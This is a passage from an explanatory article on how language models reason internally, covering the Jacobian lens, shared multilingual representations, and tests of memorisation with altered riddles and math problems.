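A model could look up the facts in these questions, but Gurnee and colleagues found similar states in tasks where the model has to plan or calculate. They gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When they swapped this for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned rhyme had therefore affected the word before it.

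In another task, the model had chosen A on its last turn and learned that the outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these states reversed the model's choice in both versions. Nanda found this example especially convincing because he could see no reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at that point except to choose its next letter.

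The clearest sequence of steps came from Opus 4.5 and the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model answered 49 without writing anything else. Calculating this takes three steps:

4 + 17 = 21  
21 × 2 = 42  
42 + 7 = 49

In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 roughly 8 percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed this order by replacing internal vectors at different depths and checking where this changed the calculation. Nanda notes that they found the same layers using number vectors they had derived without the lens.

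If this spacing is typical, a single forward pass can perform only a few steps that depend on one another. That would be consistent with the trouble Baherwani and colleagues' Qwen model had with deeply nested expressions. But one expression in one model is too little evidence to establish a general rate.

The lens works well here even though swaps of number words mostly failed, which is also puzzling. One difference is that the number in the swap experiment was part of the prompt, while the model had to calculate 21 and 42.

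### What continues without the J-space

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the passage changed languages. The model correctly answered yes with and without the swap, so it must have compared the sentences using information outside the swapped direction. Across eight passages, the swap changed almost every answer that required the model to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect on how the model continued the text or whether it detected the change of language.

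A test with line lengths shows that a model can hold the same information in more than one form. The researchers gave the model text with line breaks at a regular width, which it had to continue, name or use in a further step:

| Task | Original output | After swapping numbers in the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
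| Give the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

When the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, although the model must have kept track of the length to know where to break the line. Numbers appeared when the model was asked for the length, and even more often when it had to find the first letter of a number it never wrote.

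Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model uses the J-space when it has to report information or use it flexibly, and bypasses it for tasks they call automatic. This is partly true by definition, because they suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't require the J-space. They also say they can't predict which tasks will need it. But the experiments do show that some processing depends on the J-space much more than other processing does, even when both use the same fact.

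### Written steps as a substitute

If the J-space holds intermediate results, removing its contents should do the most damage when the model can't write those results down. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing (ablating) the ten strongest token directions at each position from the model's vectors, in varying numbers of layers. With the most extensive ablation, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's next-word predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text.

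They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on a range of tasks. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, judging whether a review was positive, and finding answers in a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries and simple ciphers, it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. The MMLU result agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that other models' answers were often available before the models had written much reasoning. Many MMLU questions may not require a series of steps, either written or internal.

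On GSM8K's school math problems, ablation did substantially less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. For example, if it writes 21 in the calculation above, it no longer has to keep that number available inside the network.

The ablation's design may exaggerate the difference. It spared any token among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, so that it wouldn't simply block the words the model was about to write. A model that is about to write "21" as one of its steps will usually have that number among those outputs, so the ablation leaves it alone. But if the model answers directly, 21 is an intermediate result that it isn't about to write, and the ablation can remove it. A model that writes its steps also has more chances to recover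 from a mistake.

Still, the result fits the other evidence that a model can do some of the same reasoning either in writing or internally. How much it needs to write down may also depend on how much it can hold in the J-space at once. At each comma in a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words the model had already read. However, the model can also retrieve earlier vectors through attention, so this is not a limit on its total memory.

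Nanda argues that tools such as the Jacobian lens will matter more for monitoring as larger models do more in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could help but isn't sufficient, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

### The method on other models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal states, so independent tests have to use other models. Nanda considers the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, where his group used only 25 passages to compute each J. Swaps weakly affected what the model reported, and the layers formed similar but less distinct bands. The experiments with several languages also worked.

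The results most relevant to silent reasoning replicated less well. Besides having difficulty with two-hop questions, the group could not reproduce the results on rhyme planning or arithmetic. Nanda says the group may have made mistakes in its experiments, or Qwen may be a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but until someone reproduces these results, the evidence for planned rhymes and ordered arithmetic steps in the J-space comes mainly from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

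Neuronpedia, a website where people can inspect language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. Its staff report that Qwen answers the question about webs correctly without a chain of thought, with "spiders" at the top of the readout. They also found that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models, so they had to apply the swaps to fewer layers to get the intended result.

An independent test applied the Jacobian lens to the two smallest versions of GPT-2, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. The lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger. This is weak evidence against the claims about reasoning, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same weakness and regard it as an advantage, since they want to find concepts that the model is using but not about to write.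 In the GPT-2 test, the lens was also worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is harder to dismiss. But the test included no questions with unstated intermediate answers and no swaps, and such small models may not be capable of this kind of reasoning.

### One country or the other

The swaps treat "spider" and "ant" as separate items that one can exchange, although the network represents both with continuous numbers. Gurnee and colleagues tested how sharply a model distinguishes such items by blending two countries. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for the country with a mixture:

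(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here e_A and e_B are the input vectors for the two countries. As α increased from 0 to 1, the model's vectors in the early layers moved gradually from country B to country A. In layers from about 38% of the way through the network onward, they stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. The measurement didn't use the lens, so the lens can't have created the effect.

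Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the study, connect such results with symbols in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. In their view, high-level human thought uses symbols and grammars, which a continuous network of neurons can imitate by behaving in an all-or-none way. They point out that the lens readouts are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest, as they would expect from a continuous system that emulates discrete symbols.

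Spiky readouts and abrupt switches would also occur in a network that only sorts its inputs into categories. A symbol also has to take part in rules that don't depend on what it stands for, and neither result tests this. The lens can't show how concepts relate to one another. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise its concepts in ways the lens can't detect.

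### Words by construction

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can only describe a model's states in terms of tokens. Its readouts would therefore consist of words even if the model didn't think in words. The lens also misses or splits up concepts that have no single-token name. For example, it showed "blackmail" only as "black".

The method does not guarantee that the swaps will work. It selects directions that make the model more likely to write a certain word, and the "spider" direction could have done that without affecting how many legs the model gave the animal. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's vectors, but the experiment with the split averages indicates that this small part has most of the effect on two-hop answers. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers also amplify token directions up to about ten times as strongly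 as random ones. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to concern things like grammar and the layout of the text.

Gurnee and colleagues developed another method, the template lens, to include names longer than one token. They had Claude write many passages in which a given word would naturally come next, and recorded a model's internal vectors just before that word. The direction for the word is the average of these vectors, adjusted for what is common to all words. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven inside the model during a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German. Swaps worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens, whereas the original lens did much worse on longer names. The restriction to single tokens therefore seems to come from the original lens, not from the model.

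Nanda also thinks it very unlikely that a model's concepts correspond one to one with its tokens. Qwen's vocabulary contains some Chinese phrases as single tokens, and his group found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens when the model processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the model's vectors away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun. The result is preliminary, because the group chose the prompts by hand and pushing the vectors can disrupt a model in other ways. If the result is correct, Qwen has an internal state that represents a sentence's need for interpretation, and the lens could detect it only because the vocabulary happens to include a phrase for it.

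Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether states linked to words have a special role in language models. They suggest that such states may have one because a model can act only by producing tokens, and a state that already resembles the output needs little translation. They predict that models that also generate images might develop a visual part of the J-space. Even in a text model, a state linked to a word in one language can contribute to an answer in another. Swapping the English "big" for "long" changed an answer the model gave in Chinese.

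## One idea in several languages

A concept should stay the same when its wording changes, and translation changes wording more than most other rewording does. If a model has an internal state for the idea "big", the same state should help it answer a question in English, Spanish or Chinese.

Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the model's middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers then swapped the directions for these two English words with those for "long" and "longer", just as they had swapped "spider" for "ant". The model now gave the wrong answer, 长 ("long"), so changing the directions for English words had changed the Chinese answer to match.

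The lens also showed the word "Chinese". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English in these layers and separately represents the language it has to translate into.

### Three explanations of the swap

That is one explanation, but at least two others fit the same result:

- English words: the model turns the question into English, finds the word "big" and translates it.
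- Shared concepts: the model has a state for "big" that belongs to no language, but lies closest to the English word because most of the training text was English.
- Biased readout: the state is about equally close to the words of several languages, and the lens ranks the English ones higher.

In his review of the Anthropic paper, Neel Nanda gives two reasons to take the last of these seriously. First, a model's vectors for the same word in different languages are probably similar, and may differ mainly by a component for the language. Second, the vectors for English tokens may be slightly longer, since English tokens are more common. A token's score depends on its vector's length as well as its direction. For example, if a state points equally towards "big" and 大 but the vector for "big" is 20% longer, the scores could be 12 and 10, and softmax would then make "big" about seven times as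 probable. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that these vectors have an average length of 1.52 in Meta's Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Lengths therefore do vary by this much, but the figure doesn't show whether the English vectors are the longer ones.

The swap doesn't rule out a biased readout either. If a state contains a units of "big" and b units of "long", the swap formula from the previous section simplifies to:

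h′ − h = (a − b)(v_long − v_big)

Suppose Nanda is right that each direction is the sum of a meaning and a language. The subtraction gives (LONG + English) − (BIG + English) = LONG − BIG, so the English part cancels. Replacing 大 with 长 would move the state in the same direction. In this idealised case, the changed answer would be good evidence that the two languages share a meaning, but no evidence that the model thinks in English.

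Nanda finds the multilingual results only mildly interesting and says his overall view doesn't depend on them. He still thinks they suggest Claude represents things in English by default, and suspects Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

### English in the middle of Llama 2

Before the Jacobian lens existed, Wendler and colleagues studied whether Llama 2 has an inner language. They chose this model because 89.7% of its training text was English. Only 0.13% was Chinese, though that still came to 2.6 billion tokens. Their prompts gave four words with translations and then a fifth word to translate, such as the French "fleur" ("flower") into Chinese. They used 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are each a single token, so they could use the logit lens to read the probability of each version at every layer.

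In the largest model, which has 80 layers, they found three stages:

- Layers 1–40: almost every token was about equally probable, and neither language stood out.
- Layers 41–70: the English word, such as "flower", was the most probable.
- Layers 71–80: the Chinese word, 花, took over.

The same happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, but when it only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English.

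Wendler and colleagues argue that the model works in shared concepts that are biased towards English, although this looks like translation by way of English. They measured how closely the model's vectors lined up with output tokens in general. On their scale, the figure stayed at around 20% while English was the leading language, and rose to 30% only when Chinese replaced it. Most of what the vectors contained in the English stage therefore had little to do with any word the model might write next.

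Their data come from the logit lens, though, which shows only what the vectors resemble. It can't detect information outside the directions of the output tokens, where the researchers think much of the concept is.

### Moving a book into another prompt

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used interventions instead. They ran Llama 2 7B on two translation prompts. One asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. The answer to the lemon prompt depended on the layer:

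| Layer of the copied vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied vector determined that the answer should be in Italian but not yet that it should mean "book", so the model wrote "limone", which was not the answer to either prompt. The pattern held on average over 200 pairs of prompts. The researchers mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse, that the concept was settled before the language. In both cases, language and meaning entered at different depths, so a researcher can change one without changing the other.

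That still leaves open whether "book" has one state or a separate state for each language. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for "book" from prompts in several languages, then replaced the vectors for "lemon" in the French prompt with the average. The model translated the average into Chinese as "book", and did so better than when the researchers used a vector from a single language. If each language had its own state, the average should have been a mixture that the model couldn't use. They found the same in six other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. A model could also write a definition of the averaged concept.

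This is strong evidence for a shared state, at least for single words in translation tasks, but it doesn't show that the state is neutral between languages. If the model had already turned "Buch" and "libro" into the English "book", averaging the two states would also give "book", and translation would work just as well. Telling these possibilities apart requires models trained on less English.

### Models trained on less English

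According to *LinguaMap* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues' study of the Dallas question also described circuits that several languages share, and found that models often use English as the default internal representation. Outsiders can't vary Claude's training mixture, so that study couldn't settle whether the shared circuits depend on English.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used the same kind of tool on models they had trained themselves. The text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and the share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%. They broke each model's computation down into features and measured how evenly a feature was active across the languages:

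H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. After rescaling, H is 0 for a feature that is active in only one language and 1 for a feature that is equally active in all five. The score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The researchers then trained a model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its score rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6 of 12.

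English therefore isn't necessary for a model to develop features shared across languages. Harrasse and colleagues could also suppress one output language and substitute another by changing a small set of features in the final layers. This agrees with the finding that language and meaning are separable. But the models are small, with about 178 million parameters, and a feature can be active in five languages without playing the same role in each. In even smaller models with four layers, the middle layers did not stand out.

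Models trained separately on different languages can develop similar internal structure. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* compares small models from a family covering 350 languages, each trained on only one language. Given sentences with the same meaning, the models arranged them internally in similar ways, which they could not have learned by translating into English. The similarity was greater for models with more training data and for more closely related languages.

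A model may still lean towards the languages it knows best. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models of the same size on 166 words, using the logit lens to find which language was most probable in the middle layers:

| Model | Training text | Writing Japanese | Writing Chinese | Writing French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English | English | English | English |
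| Swallow | Llama 2 plus further training, 90% of it in Japanese | English and Japanese | English and Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More Japanese than English | More English than Japanese |

LLM-jp seems to use an internal state shared across languages, whose nearest words depend on the training text and the language of the answer. Its results are hard to explain if the model always translates into one inner language.

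Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers vary by culture, such as the month in which Japanese schools start the year (April). The answers read from the middle layers at first fitted the culture of the inner language, and later layers corrected them. If the readout were merely biased towards English tokens, it should have produced the English word for the right month. This suggests that the inner language can affect the content of an answer, though the set of questions was small.

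The evidence on Chinese models is thinner, but it fits Nanda's guess about a mixture. In Qwen3-4B and a larger distillation of DeepSeek-R1, Phan and colleagues found that the words closest to the vector that made models better at spotting mistakes included English words such as "Nope" and "Wait" and Chinese expressions for "but actually" and "but yet". The vector is an average over many runs, so it could combine an English state with a Chinese one. But the result shows that the closest words aren't always all English.

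*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found many Chinese tokens in the layers of Qwen-3 before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese did. Chinese and Japanese share so many characters that the researchers could only classify tokens as English or non-English.

Written reasoning also reflects the training text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that two Qwen models solved school mathematics problems at least as well when they wrote their steps in Chinese as in English. But with steps in English, Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% of the problems posed in English and 79.2% of those posed in Swahili. Even if a model has a concept shared across languages, it may not be able to use it equally well from each of them.

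### Three readouts of the same vectors

The comparisons between models mostly rely on the logit lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether other methods would find the same inner language. They gave models exam questions in languages other than English and read the same internal vectors with the logit lens and two other methods:

- The tuned lens works like the logit lens, but first adjusts the vector with a map that researchers have trained to predict the last layer.
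- A cluster method never turns the vector into words. It compares the vector with the model's typical vectors for text in each language.

The logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The methods disagreed throughout training in the two models with earlier versions available. So part of the evidence that models "think in English" comes from the choice of method, as the biased-readout explanation predicts.

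The other methods are biased too. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the final output, so it will tend to find the output's language even if the model passed through English on the way. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The cluster method can detect which language a vector came from, but a vector can keep a trace of its source language and still represent a shared concept. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which method is right, and they made no interventions.

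On translations between two languages other than English, the logit lens showed English as a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. A preference for English tokens could explain this difference if it grew with the share of English in training, but not if it were fixed. It might grow that way because training on more English might also lengthen the English vectors.

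This problem affects interventions less because they don't depend on how a method ranks words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, added vectors to models' internal states to influence text in other languages. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was reading and writing. This is evidence that the models really do lean towards English, though English vectors may also work better because the models have learned English more precisely.

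Larger models don't seem to be uniformly more neutral between languages. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), larger models gave more weight in their intermediate layers to answers in the language of the question, although the English versions were usually more accurate. The paper argues that accuracy falls as a model moves away from the space its languages share.

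Shared concepts that lean towards the main training languages explain most of these results. The English-words explanation doesn't easily explain the results from the model trained without English, and a biased readout can't explain why an averaged representation of "book" works so well. But a model trained mostly on English may still translate some words into English, and studies of single words can't show how often this happens in longer reasoning.

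### Language and thought in people

Researchers also disagree about whether human thought depends on language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued in 2024 that it doesn't, and that language is mainly a tool for communication. Part of the evidence comes from brain imaging. Hearing or reading sentences activates a network of brain areas that stays inactive when people work with numbers, interpret actions or consider what someone else believes.

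Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, reply that separate brain areas don't prove that thought is independent of language, because language may have shaped how the other areas work. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some non-verbal reasoning tests and may fail to see that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. But they can understand other people's beliefs fairly well, which suggests that language helps people develop this ability more than it helps them use it.

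Lupyan and colleagues argue that words provide compact representations of ideas that few people would invent for themselves. Their main example is number words. People who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society where everyone else counts.

The brain imaging shows that a system can reason about numbers without using the parts that process sentences. It can't show that language models do this, because they learn mainly from text and have a very different structure. The experiment in which Claude named a French author but continued to write fluent Spanish is loosely parallel, since it separated writing a language from reasoning about it. Lupyan and colleagues warn against reading too much into such separations. A model may use different circuits for grammar and for medical diagnosis, but it learned both from language.

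Lupyan and colleagues say that language can shape thought without being the medium of thought, so their argument doesn't imply that models think in words. It does make it plausible that concepts a model learns from text would follow the vocabulary of its main training language, even if its internal states aren't words. But evidence from children and stroke patients can't confirm this for models. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks without language would do poorly at analogies and at understanding other minds.

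## Familiar riddles and reworded problems

A model could have an internal state for "big" that works in several languages and still answer many questions by recalling similar ones from its training text. Researchers can check for such recall by altering a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, or by rewording it without changing the answer.

### Answers from a table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation without reasoning. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies could be as good as a person's, but Block argued that the intelligence in them belongs to the programmers. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how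 it produces its answers as well as on what they are.

John Searle made a related argument about understanding in 1980, known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that specifies which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. The replies read like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common objection is that the whole system, including the rulebook and the person's notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise all of it and still not understand a word of Chinese.

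Block's machine can only look things up, whereas Searle's rulebook could contain any program, even one that forms concepts and combines them. Altered questions can therefore provide evidence that a model doesn't work like Block's machine, but they can't rebut Searle's argument, which would apply equally to a model that passed every test.

No real model could contain Block's full table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 20 tokens is:

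50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

There are more possible twenty-token prompts than atoms in the observable universe, which contains about 10⁸⁰. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but if just ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, or a hundred million for every parameter in a trillion-parameter model. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be conceivable.

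Templates need much less storage. Suppose a model has learned that when someone picks *a* kiwis on Friday, *b* on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, the total is 3*a* + *b*. With 1,000 possible names and 100 possible values for each number, this one template covers ten million questions. A model with enough templates could do well on a test of common problems, and it would do some real calculation. It would go wrong when a question looked like one of its templates but needed a different solution.

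### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a driver with broken headlights avoids a black dog in a town painted black, where a power failure has put out the street lights. The answer is that it is daytime. In the altered version, it is night and the street lights are working, so the driver sees the dog by their light. A model that replies "it was daytime" has given the familiar answer and contradicted the question. In another riddle, the original question is what to call a fly without wings, and the answer is "a walk". The altered question is about a fly with wings, so the answer is just "a fly".

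The researchers gave all 60 riddles to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper. These are the shares of correct answers, including four of the nine models:

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
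| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the question contained a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles.

To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that remembered answers caused some of the errors. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and Gemini solved far more of the altered versions than Claude did. Evidently, a model can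 know a riddle well without giving the remembered answer to the altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models don't evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick, but their data suggest a weaker conclusion. The models used inventive reasoning in 82.7% of their answers to genuine riddles and 49.7% of their answers to altered ones, so they must have responded somewhat to the changed words. Among people, the share fell further, from 63.3% to 11.6%. All the models also ran without their extended reasoning modes, which might have helped them notice that the familiar answer didn't fit.

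### The same logic in new words

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test that included reasoning models. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. For 64 of these, they also wrote a third version with the same easy logic as the edited puzzle but a different story.

One of the originals concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the three counts by −1, −1 and +2. Adding 2 has the same effect on the remainder after division by 3 as subtracting 1, so each meeting lowers all three remainders by 1, with 0 becoming 2. The remainders start at 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ. The chameleons therefore can't all end up one colour, because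 the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all 47 end up maroon. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. OpenAI's o1 answered the edited puzzle correctly, but it did so by working through the old argument about remainders and finding that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons ending up the same colour. It never described pairing the purple chameleons with the yellow ones. A model can reach a correct answer with a borrowed method, which is one reason some tests with visual puzzles ask models to state their rules.

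The accuracy of five models on the 64 puzzles was:

| Model | Original | Made easy | Made easy and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the easy puzzle no longer resembled the famous one, so they could follow the logic of at least some puzzles they had got wrong. OpenAI's o3 was the only one of these five models that did at least as well on the easy versions as on the originals, although its score on the full set of 97 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

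Resemblance to the originals may not explain all the errors, because o1 still failed 41% of the reworded puzzles, though it may have recognised some of them despite the rewording. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that stronger models sometimes named the original of a disguised probability problem. The study reworded classic paradoxes but kept their structure, and accuracy fell by over 20% on average. It also altered the Monty Hall problem, a famous game-show puzzle, so that the correct choice is to stay with the first door instead of switching.

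Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model used its chain of thought to argue for the familiar answer. It dismissed the correct reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

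### Names, numbers and smaller kiwis

The best-known test with altered mathematics problems is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Another set of problems included a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

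| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that models match patterns and don't reason formally. They mention the Chinese room, but their objection is closer to Block's because it concerns how the models find their answers.

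The effect of new names and numbers is weak evidence for this view. With only 100 original questions, a score of 96% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain o1-preview's drop of 3.3. Other researchers argued that the original scores should count as a sample too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops would then not be statistically significant. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The effect of the irrelevant clauses is much too large for chance to explain.

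Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied how an irrelevant clause affects Llama-3.3-70B. Using problems the model had solved, they read its vectors at each of its 80 layers just before it gave its answer. Up to about layer 22, a probe could often tell which people and objects were in the story. After that, the probe's accuracy was close to chance. The numbers from the problem became readable at layer 40, and the answer only in later layers.

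Between layers 22 and 36, the model seems to select which operations to perform. No probe could detect such a plan directly, so the researchers took pairs of problems that differed by one operation and replaced the vectors for one question with those for the other. Replacing them before layer 22 had the full effect on the probability of the answer. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to about a fifth, presumably because the model had already extracted the necessary information from the question.

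Irrelevant clauses caused errors at this planning stage. Qu and Gomes identified attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that processed the irrelevant clause. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. Strengthening the opposing heads by a single factor corrected 51% of the failures without retraining. In these cases the model could already solve the problem, but it gave too much weight to a clause that usually would have mattered. The other 49% might have a different cause, or the adjustment might be too crude to correct them.

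Llama-3.3 is a 2024 model, and newer ones have had mixed results on related tests:

- *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows o3 trying to use the numbers in an irrelevant sentence, though this is a single conversation.
- Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 variants of the same 100 problems. The stronger of four models, which included the reasoning model o4-mini, coped well with paraphrases. But all four did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem.
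- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 52% for Claude Opus 4.6.

All the models in the AIME test handled substitutions of meaning relatively well. The open models had the most trouble with distorted syntax and visually encoded text, and many of their errors may therefore have come from reading the problem rather than solving it. So the strongest 2026 models don't seem to need a problem to be presented in its original form, but this test doesn't show how they would respond to the problem with the five small kiwis.

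### Facts that work in one direction

A template may also be too narrow because the model has learned a fact in only one order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". They invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that, when given only the description, a model trained this way assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

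This is less surprising given how models learn. Training on that sentence teaches the model to predict the film from the director's name but doesn't require it to predict the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that performance depends heavily on the training objective. On one of the reversed tasks, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80%.

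More ordinary training data doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024. A reasoning model might get around the problem by listing possible directors and recalling what each one directed, but this would work only if the list included Barrington. A model can also usually reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so it has the idea that "A is B" implies "B is A". As with the invented facts about Russ and Hay, the difficulty seems to be in how training stores a new fact. The stored fact still fails the combination requirement for concepts, because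 the model can use it to answer one kind of question but not another.

### Defining a rhyme and writing one

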